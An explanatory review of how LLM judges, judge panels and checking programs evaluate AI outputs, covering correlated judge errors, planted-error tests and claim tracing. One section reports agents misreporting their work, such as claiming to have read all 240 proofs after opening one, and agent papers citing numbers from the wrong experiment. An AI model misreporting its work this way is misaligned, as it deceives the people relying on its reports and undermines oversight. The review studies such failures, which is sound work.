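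The experts saw one finding at a time without knowing which system had made it. Twelve of them rated 23 findings about the spreadsheet logs for correctness, depth, evidence and how easily someone could act on them. Insights Generator scored slightly higher on depth and CC Subagents on correctness, but no difference was statistically significant. The experts agreed very little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They had about two hours in total, or five minutes per finding, to check claims about 250 logs.

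The near tie is consistent with the pairwise result because a win rate measures how often one report is better, not by how much, so a small but consistent advantage can produce a large gap. Claude's scores for the two systems' spreadsheet reports were also close, at 1.20 and 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. The pairwise result may also depend on the report as a whole, since good findings can repeat one another or leave out the main problem.

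### Whether engineers do better with the report

Manglik and colleagues treat usefulness as the deciding measure. They gave twelve professional engineers a report on the spreadsheet agent's failures, without saying which system wrote it. Six engineers received one system's report and six received the other's. Each engineer had an hour and a half to improve the prompts and code around the agent's model, with help from a coding assistant. The researchers then ran each revised agent three times on 100 new tasks.

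The group with Insights Generator's report finished 14.2 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 24.8. The lead remained statistically significant no matter which engineer the researchers left out. Unlike grading against a reference list, this test doesn't require anyone to decide how many findings a paragraph contains, and a true finding that no annotator expected can still help an engineer fix the agent.

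However, everyone in a group read the same report, so the experiment compares two reports rather than two systems. Another run of either system might have produced a better or worse report. The score also doesn't show which findings were true, because an engineer could ignore a false finding without harm or make a useful change for the wrong reason.

The experiment had no group without a report, so it can't show how much of the 30-point improvement came from reading one. In a separate automated test on spreadsheet tasks, a coding agent that saw only the program's source code, with no logs or report, raised the pass rate from just over 40% to 80% in one trial and 76% in another. With Insights Generator's reports, it reached 80% and 88%.

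Reports helped much less on the long office tasks. The eight engineers who read Insights Generator's reports finished about one point above the original agent, and the eight who read CC Subagents' reports finished about one point below it. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

The automated test on these tasks had mixed results. The original agent solved about 31 of 144 tasks. With Insights Generator's reports, the best version solved 42, the highest figure in the test, but the researchers picked that version from seven rounds of changes by its score on the test tasks themselves. The version picked by its score on separate validation tasks solved only 28. A coding agent that read the raw logs without any report solved 39 under either selection method, after only two rounds. The figure for each improved agent comes from a single trial, and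 validation scores predicted test scores poorly, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

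## Panels of judges and the errors they share

If one judge on a panel misreads a finding, the others can outvote it. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong and that voters make their mistakes independently.

For an odd number k of judges, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

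P = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of k. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. The chance that all three members of a small panel are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges the figure is 90.1%, and with 25 it is about 98%.

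Judges are independent if knowing that one got an item wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. If all nine judges always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right 70% of the time, the same as each judge.

Lenient judges also break the theorem's other assumption, because they accept most wrong outputs. Majority voting then makes these errors more common. A majority of nine judges like the example judge from the first section, voting independently, would accept almost every correct output but reject only about 5% of the wrong ones, compared with 25% for one such judge. A rule that requires fewer votes to reject an output, such as Jain and colleagues' minority veto, catches more wrong outputs.

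### Nine judges from seven model families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent real judges are by testing nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural-language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Comparing a finding with an entry on a reference list is a similar task. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For every item, 100 people had chosen a label, and their most common choice counted as correct.

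Each judge's results on a dataset form a row of 1,000 ones and zeros, with a one for each error. Kohli calculated the correlation between these rows for all 36 pairs of judges. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation (φ) was 0.391.

A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average of k judges' errors has variance

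σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges' errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This panel's nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same correlation φ, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 votes and 100 judges to 2.52. Adding more judges brings the total closer to 1/φ, about 2.6 votes, but never above it.

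The panel was barely better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other datasets. The last row of the table is for RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
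| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If judges this accurate made their errors independently, they would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

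Choosing judges from different developers did little to help. Judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs all paired judges from different families. A judge's preference for its own family's answers is therefore a separate problem from the errors that judges share. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the better judges more heavily, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's result and the result predicted for independent judges.

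### Is the best member a fair comparison?

A developer can't tell which judge is best without some labelled items. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. With 100 labelled items, each judge's measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which is more than the 7.4 points between the best and worst judges on MNLI. A developer with few labels could easily pick the wrong judge, and using a panel is a reasonable way to reduce that risk.

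Earlier work may have been more favourable to panels because of what it compared them with. Kohli writes that *Replacing Judges with Juries*, the 2024 proposal for mixed panels, compared them with the average individual judge. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) instead describes the same result as a panel of smaller models beating a single frontier model at as little as a seventh of the cost. Neither comparison would show whether a panel beats its own best member.

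Some of the errors that judges appear to share may also reflect disagreement among people, which was common on these items. If 55 people chose one label and 45 another, a judge that sides with the 45 has a defensible reading, but Kohli's method counts it as an error. Several judges with that reading then appear to share a mistake. Kohli therefore looked separately at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed. The nine judges were worth 2.67 votes there, which is higher but still far from nine. Ten simulated human votes per item, drawn from the 100 labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets, so ambiguous items reduce the value of human votes too, though by less.

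Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, dealt with the ambiguity more directly. They ran 32 models on the same three datasets and compared the split among the judges with the split among the 100 people, so that a panel would score well for reproducing a real disagreement. They then calculated how many randomly chosen human answers per item would estimate the human split as well as the panel did, and got 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 for the three datasets. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised the highest figure only to 4.0. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges counted as 2.0 to 2.2 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges did.

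Choosing a panel's members carefully may help a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. They could always find a more accurate panel whose errors were also more varied, often by swapping a strong judge for a much weaker one. When they picked the panel with the most varied errors from those that beat the original, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

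### Newer judges and larger panels

The ceiling of 2.6 votes applies only if new judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, exceeded it by mixing strong and weak models. These are their results on 400 pairs of answers from a newer version of RewardBench:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
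|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three frontier models made few errors, but they often made the same ones, so their panel had only 1.41 effective votes. It was still the most accurate panel in the table. The eleven-judge panel had far more effective votes but was less accurate.

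The effective number of votes is therefore a poor guide to which panel to use. It measures how varied the judges' errors are, and a bad judge makes them more varied. A tenth judge that guessed at random would raise Kohli's figure from 2.18 to 2.62, although its votes would contain no information. A developer who wants an accurate panel has to test it on labelled items.

Mixing did work better on 300 pairs about safety, where the panel of eleven judges reached 71.3% and the panel of three frontier models reached 68.0%. The three-model panel scored below the 71% that its members averaged individually.

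An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges with the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The majority was wrong on 319 RewardBench pairs, and on 104 of those it would have been right without one cluster of judges that tended to fail together. They needed the correct answers to find these cases, so they could diagnose the errors but do not yet have a method for correcting them.

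Shared errors also matter for statistics. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers from two systems, they produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent observations. In one group of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of resampled sets when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. Anyone who reports a confidence interval for a panel's result should therefore calculate it over items, not votes.

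Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed set of answers, and Kohli warns that open-ended grading may differ. The limited evidence on open-ended grading suggests that the problem remains. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports a typical correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges scoring open-ended answers. If that range also holds for their errors, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1.4 to 3.3 independent votes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a page or product. Their predictions were compared with what users did, not with an annotator's opinion. A panel of 16 votes was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes, and judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

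Larger panels can still be more accurate than very small ones. *VoirDire* (2026) proposes calibrating judges before combining them, and tests this on 12 datasets. The full panel did better than two judges on 11 of them. On the six datasets with yes-or-no or preference questions, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 10 points. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because two judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth only 1.44 votes, so adding more can still help. Kohli found that five judges provided 90% of the nine-judge panel's effective votes.

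### Repeated votes, debates and rubrics

The simplest panel is one model asked several times, and it adds almost nothing to a single vote. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge up to five times per item, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. On LLMBar, a set of tricky answer pairs they also used for their bias tests, the error correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was wrong more often than right, a majority of five independent votes would have been right only about 43% of the time.

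Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 points. Yang and colleagues' predictions came within a point. They gave each item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a distribution that spreads out as the correlation rises. When the correlation is close to 1, most items have a probability near 0 or 1, so asking again mostly repeats the same answer. Some of the fit is automatic, because they estimated the correlation from the same votes. Panels of different models also did worse than predicted for independent judges.

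They also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds, and measured large gains in accuracy for some pairs. One such pair, Qwen3 4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1, did no better than GLM-5.1 alone. The pair's accuracy rose by 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself. The 24-point gain is also uncertain, because the software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default answer and didn't record how often it did so.

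Judges of very different design can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges applied rubrics to material from seven benchmarks, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The researchers compared the median verdict of a group of judges with that of the most accurate judge. They tried this with whole rubrics and single criteria, with more reasoning and with more expensive models. The median was never clearly better, because the 95% interval for the difference never lay entirely above zero. As in Kohli's study, they picked the best judge in hindsight.

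The LLM judges repeated the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on one decision model's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The figures for the other decision model were 86.5% and 48%. Sending only a decision model's uncertain verdicts to another judge therefore can't fix these errors. With the cheaper LLM judges, this approach often saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the uncertainty threshold was chosen in hindsight.

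Some of these errors may come from the rubrics rather than the models. The LLM judges and the first decision model gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven datasets with graded scales. On learners' essays, 36% of the human raters' verdicts were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% for any of these judges. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. If so, clearer instructions could correct all the judges at once, but adding another judge with the same instructions would not help.

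### Panels on German law exams

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of law exams, offers some of the best evidence for panels. It had 27 models grade students' answers on the German scale from 0 to 18 points, and measured their agreement with expert grades by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. It also tested two panels of three open models, one of larger models and one of smaller ones, combining each panel's grades by taking either the median or the lowest.

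With the full grading context, meaning both a rubric and a sample solution, the results were:

| Grader | Criminal law (71 answers) | Public law (16 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger trio, best member | 0.453 | 0.790 |
| Larger trio, median | 0.467 | 0.881 |
| Smaller trio, best member | 0.336 | 0.789 |
| Smaller trio, median | 0.365 | 0.767 |
| Smaller trio, lowest grade | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.599 | 0.911 |

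Pooling helped in most of these comparisons, but the paper's headline gain of 0.15 (0.488 versus 0.336) comes from one trio, in one subject, under the lowest-grade rule. Using the lowest grade instead of a vote makes the panel stricter, which helps if the models are too generous. They probably were, since even the larger trio's median was at least two points too high on 53.5% of the criminal-law answers. Subtracting a point or two from a single model's grades might have had a similar effect, but the researchers did not test this.

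The median, which is closer to a majority vote, produced smaller gains. It raised agreement by 0.01 and 0.03 in criminal law. In public law, it raised agreement by 0.09 with the larger trio and lowered it by 0.02 with the smaller one, but 16 answers are too few to support firm conclusions from either figure. The researchers also chose the trios by how well the models had graded these same exams. GPT-5 alone did better than every panel, so the main reason to pool open models here is that a university can run them on its own computers and keep students' answers private.

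A panel can also score much lower than its best member. When the models received neither the rubric nor the solution, one member of the larger trio scored 0.501 in public law, while the other two scored 0.113 and 0.153. The median of the three models' grades scored 0.144.

*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, overstates this result. It cites the result as evidence that pooled models follow examiners more closely than any single model, by up to 0.15, but GPT-5's scores contradict the first part of that claim. *GPBAM* also takes the median of its three judges' grades, while the 0.15 came from taking the lowest grade.

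Human examiners seem to gain much more from pooling. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of legal grading, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, but the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96 because averaging removed most of the individual quirks. However, reliability measures whether another group of similar graders would give the same grades, so a bias that all 17 professors shared would not lower it. A panel of LLMs could be just as reliable and still repeat errors its members share.

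### Checking agreement against sources

Developers often send an item for further checking when the judges disagree, but this can't catch an error that every judge makes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes checking the items on which the judges agree instead, if a test shows that the panel's agreement is risky.

Their panel has three small open models that decide from memory whether a factual claim is true. The test uses labelled claims and counts a miss when a judge accepts a false one. It flags the panel if the judges' misses have an average correlation above 0.15 and all three judges miss the same claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent judges would, provided that chance is an unlikely explanation. For example, if each judge misses 40% of false claims, three independent judges would all miss the same one 6.4% of the time. A panel that did so 20% of the time would have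 about three times the expected rate.

If the panel is flagged, every claim that a majority accepts goes back to the same three judges, this time with a trusted source. Claims that the majority rejects stay rejected. Zhou and Lin tested this on claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, after changing a number or a name in half of them. They used half of the claims for the test and the other half to measure the results, and repeated this with ten random splits:

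| Policy | False claims accepted, changed numbers | True claims accepted, changed numbers | False claims accepted, changed names | True claims accepted, changed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no sources | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Sources only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Sources for every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

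JuryProbe removed all the false acceptances and used fewer source checks than checking every claim, about 50% fewer on the changed numbers and 62% fewer on the changed names. But it accepted only 58% to 64% of the true claims, because it never rechecks a rejected claim. Checking every claim except those that all three judges rejected might be a better compromise. In the number test, this would have accepted 76% of the true claims and none of the false ones, with about 70% as many source checks as checking every claim.

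The improvement comes from the sources rather than the statistics about shared errors. Whenever the test flags a panel, JuryProbe checks every accepted claim, as a simpler rule would. The test only determines whether that checking is necessary, and the result was consistently "no" for just one of eight kinds of claim, an artificial set in which the false claims contradicted themselves. Skipping the check there avoided source lookups for about 28% of the claims and raised the share of false claims accepted from 0.9% to 1.3%. Checking every claim against a source, rather than only the accepted ones, did worse on this set, with 13.8% of the false claims accepted, probably because the judges compared each claim with the source and overlooked the contradiction inside it.

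A "no" also applies only to the kind of claim tested. Zhou and Lin replaced the self-contradictory claims with ones containing changed numbers and did not repeat the test. The panel then accepted up to 42.9% of the false claims.

Larger models had the same problem. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously. Checking the 44 claims against the abstracts of the relevant papers reduced the number accepted to 2.

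These results depend on having the right source. In another test with the small models and scientific claims, Zhou and Lin used a basic keyword search to find the evidence. Even when the search returned three sentences per claim, it found relevant evidence for only 44% of the false claims. The panel still accepted only 2.1% of the false claims, compared with 21.1% without sources, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 59.5% to 32.6%. With poor evidence, the judges avoided false acceptances mostly by rejecting more claims overall, including two-thirds of the true ones.

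## Planted errors in research claims, checked by models and by programs

Zhou and Lin's judges stopped accepting false claims once they could read a trusted source. For a number in a research paper, that source is often a table of results, and a program can check the number against it. He, Liu and Chen (2026) built such a program, ARATest, in *From Prose to Properties*. They planted errors in published results and compared ARATest with two LLM judges that received the same evidence. Because they had planted the errors, they knew where each one was, as with the facts removed from clinical notes and the trends planted in business tables.

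### From a sentence to a testable property

Before ARATest can check a claim, someone has to specify which cases the claim covers, which measured quantities it compares, and what relation must hold between them. For example, one paper claims that on four named datasets, a measure called LCA distance predicts image classifiers' performance on unfamiliar data better than their ordinary accuracy does. The specification lists the four datasets, points to two correlations in the paper's table for each, and requires the one for LCA distance to be higher. On a fifth dataset, LCA distance has the lower correlation (0.582 against 0.980), but the claim excludes that dataset, so it holds. If the specification had covered the whole table, the claim would have wrongly failed the check.

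Because printed numbers are rounded, the program also needs a rule for close results. It treats two values a and b as too close to call if

|a − b| < u / 2

where u is one unit in the last printed decimal place (the larger unit, if they differ). For 84.75 and 84.77, u is 0.01, so any difference of at least 0.005 counts. The verdict on a claim is "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive", and one clear failure is enough to violate a claim about every case.

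The program found a real error this way. The paper on a method called APT claims that it trains a language model 8.4 times faster than a rival method. The training times in the paper's own table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Only ratios between 8.35 and 8.45 round to 8.4, so rounding can't explain the difference. A reader would have to do the division to notice the error. The paper's authors confirmed it, and another paper's authors confirmed a similar one.

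### The program and two judges on the same evidence

For the main test, He and colleagues planted 553 errors in result tables from two machine-learning papers. Some errors swapped a method's result with a competing method's, and others changed a number just enough to reverse a comparison. After removing duplicates, they had 504 cases from the altered and unaltered tables. The claim was false in 485 cases and true in 19.

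Both judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and received the specification and the numbers. One judge could also use a calculator. The researchers counted an error as found only if the judge rejected the claim and cited a comparison that the error affected.

| | Program | Judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 553 of 553 | 342 (62%) | 319 (58%) |
| Correct verdicts | 504 of 504 | 458 (91%) | 385 (76%) |
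| False alarms on true claims | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Same verdict in all five runs | All, by design | 396 of 504 (79%) | 259 of 504 (51%) |
| Average time per check | 1.7 seconds | 15.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The program got a perfect score on errors that the researchers had designed to break the fixed rule it applies. This result is closer to a passed software test than to an estimate of how many unplanned errors the program would catch. The score also depends on the tolerance. On a sample of 24 planted errors, the program caught only six when the tolerance was widened from 0.005 to 0.02.

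The false-alarm rates are also weak evidence because there were only 19 true claims. With that few, an observed rate of zero has a 95% interval that goes up to about 17%. The share of correct verdicts is no better as a measure, because the claim was false in 96% of the cases, so a checker that called every claim false would score 96%.

The calculator's poor result is weak evidence about whether help with arithmetic is useful. The judge used the calculator in only 44 of 504 first runs, and in 37 of those it then exceeded a limit on input length and gave no verdict. In the cases that both judges completed, the judge with the calculator found slightly more errors than the judge without it (318 against 307 of 484) but gave fewer correct verdicts.

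### Rejecting a claim without finding its fault

The judge without a calculator gave the correct verdict in 91% of cases but found only 62% of the planted errors. In 127 of its 211 misses, it correctly rejected the claim because of a different comparison. In one case, the planted error affected a comparison of 29.8 with 30.8, but the judge cited 10.9 against 11.0. Someone who fixed only the comparison it cited would have left the planted error in the table.

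Of the 553 planted errors, 265 were in tables that already contradicted their claims elsewhere. A judge could reject these tables because of the original contradictions, so scoring by verdict alone could credit it with catching all 265 planted errors even if it noticed none of them.

However, the scoring was harsh, because the judge's instructions were to give enough evidence to refute the claim, not to list every fault. A judge that stopped at one valid counterexample had followed them. Counting those 127 cases as successes would raise its score to 85%. Some of the other misses were clear mistakes. In one, the judge accepted a claim even though the figures, 84.75 and 84.77, contradicted it.

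Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The judge chooses a reason for each objection from a fixed list, and an objection counts as a catch only if the reason is that the cited document was out of date. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the citation but not the documents. It objected to all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main test, where it also saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, it objected to 43 of 48 wrong answers and gave the right reason each time. Checking the reason seems to matter most when a judge lacks the evidence it needs to identify the fault.

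The false-alarm rate also depends on the judge's reasons for objecting. Gemini objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer document, but never because of the document's date. Shah and colleagues count these objections separately, which is fair when measuring whether a judge understands that a newer document replaces an older one. A developer whose system blocks every flagged answer would still have to count them as false alarms.

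A judge may give the right reason for rejecting an answer only by luck. Qwen 2.5 32B, another judge, gave the right reason for 42 of the 48 wrong answers. But it also objected to 43 of 48 correct answers as out of date or not yet published, even though these answered questions about a date before the replacement, when the old document was the right one to cite. It was evidently objecting to old documents whatever the date, which showed only in the matched set of correct answers.

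The same study shows that an incomplete reference can make a judge worse at catching errors. The researchers gave the judges a record of replacements with half the entries deleted, so that it listed some replaced documents as still in force. Of the 24 wrong answers affected, Gemini caught 23 from the documents alone but only one when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, they caught 22 and 23 again, but their false alarms about documents that had been updated without being replaced also returned.

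### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to solve 15 open research problems. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 papers four times, and only 21 passed its integrity checks.

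The judge rarely found outright cheating. It failed papers on 52% of the criteria about whether the text matched the code and on 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced to recorded results, but on only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out where the unsupported numbers came from. Of the 211 that reported results, the agent's files supported 158 and did not support 53. Forty-seven of these 53 appeared in the files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The other six had no source in the files, though an agent could have calculated them without saving the result.

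Searching the files for a reported value is therefore almost useless, and it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also checks the context:

1. It extracts each number from the paper along with the words around it.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to that number.
3. It scores how well the words around the number match the entry's label and file name.
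4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same number with its last digits changed.

The score in the third step is

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

If 16 words surround the number, the entry has six words, and four words appear in both, the score is 4 / √(18 × 16), or about 0.24. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled as half-chain entropy with a score of 0.38, and the program certified it. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

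The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each passage with the three best-matching entries and asked whether they supported the number. These are the results for all 211 numbers:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 6% | 0.06 |
| Tracing program | 49% | 87% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% | 0.59 |

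The model did better than the program by Youden's J, but it was weak on the most common kind of error, accepting 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source. The program certified too few numbers. Of the 126 it did not certify, 80 were supported, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number rather than reject it.

Acceptances were more reliable when the program and the model agreed. On the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 89% of the program's acceptances were right, as were 89% of the model's. Both accepted 52 of the numbers, and 51 of those acceptances were right. The model still depended on the program to find the entries it read.

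### What another judge and the tracing changed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the official prompt and rubric. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. The official judge's four runs agreed on 90% of the criteria, so repeating it would not have revealed this gap. Nobody checked the two judges' disagreements by hand, so the extra passes could reflect mistakes by either judge. Both ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's, and the open-weight models last. Compared with the official judge, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between developers could easily be chance.

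The official judge gave its highest marks to an agent that ran on the same model as the judge, GPT-6 Astra. Favouritism might explain this, but the tracing program, which uses no language model, also certified a larger share of that agent's numbers (76%) than of any other agent's. However, the program checked only four of the agent's papers.

The judge rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost equally, but the tracing program certified 14% of Opus's numbers and 63% of Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked Opus's main results and missed problems elsewhere. But part of the gap may come from Opus's writing. The researchers checked 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other figures, which lowers the matching score.

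### Checking what an agent has read

An agent's report can also make false claims about the work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) divided the checking among a program, a reference list and a judge. They gave agents five review tasks, including auditing the security of 100 files of code and vetting 240 mathematical proofs.

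The program checks the log of the agent's actions to find which files the agent read. A file counts as read if the output the agent received included at least one line found nowhere else. The reference list records 15 planted defects and every line needed to identify each one. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge, receives the agent's report and the program's list of unread files. It decides whether the report claims a complete review, admits that some files were not read, or doesn't mention them. In a separate step, it matches the report to the list of defects.

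Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unread 68% of the time. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it did not mention the unread files. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full, a false claim that a judge could not have detected from the report alone.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that told readers their review was incomplete missed 77%.

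Asking the judge a narrow question probably made its answers more consistent. It gave the same answer in all eight repeats for 91% of the incomplete runs. The figure for ARATest's judge without a calculator was 79% over five repeats, though with a different model. Smyth and colleagues tested only whether the judge's answers stayed the same, not whether people would agree with them.

The program also misses some false claims, because it counts a file as read once the agent has seen one line of it. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of the lines, and the program recorded a complete review. The researchers chose this lenient rule to avoid accusing agents that had read selectively, so the true rate of false claims is probably higher than they report.

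### Claims that a program can't check

Most research claims don't fit ARATest's format. He and colleagues had an AI agent try to write specifications for 243 claims from 33 sets of research records. Only 54 (22%) ended up with a faithful specification tied to evidence, and the program reached a verdict on 40. The researchers had developed the tool on these same claims, so it may cover a smaller share of claims in new papers. Of the 189 claims without such a specification, 123 needed a different kind of verification, such as a mathematical proof, and 49 were too unclear.

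The program couldn't decide some of the 54 because of rounding. One paper reports a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Rounding could have shifted each of the two scores by up to 0.05, so the true gain could be between 21.7 and 21.9, and the program can't confirm that it rounds to 21.8.

Writing the specifications also introduces errors. In a test with a smaller set of relations, an AI reviewer accepted only 18 of the agent's 24 specifications. Most of the rejected ones had changed the claim, for example by turning a rounded ratio into an inequality. Mistakes in the research records can also make the program's results wrong. The program flagged eight claims as contradicting their evidence, but in four cases the error was in the records, which software had prepared from the paper. In one of these cases, the software had swapped two column headings.

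The 553 planted errors don't test this step, because the researchers assumed in that experiment that the specifications were right. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes only from tables in two papers and one small engineering tool. The researchers altered the tool in three ways, and the program and both judges caught all three changes. No human checked the specifications.

Some faults don't belong to any single claim. For *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) had people examine AI agents' long answers to questions about cryptocurrency. They identified seven kinds of error that neither fact-checking nor an LLM judge's quality scores reliably caught, including failures to reconcile conflicting sources. After the researchers rewrote the rubric around these errors, the judge could identify the critical failures, but its scores still did not match the human annotators'.
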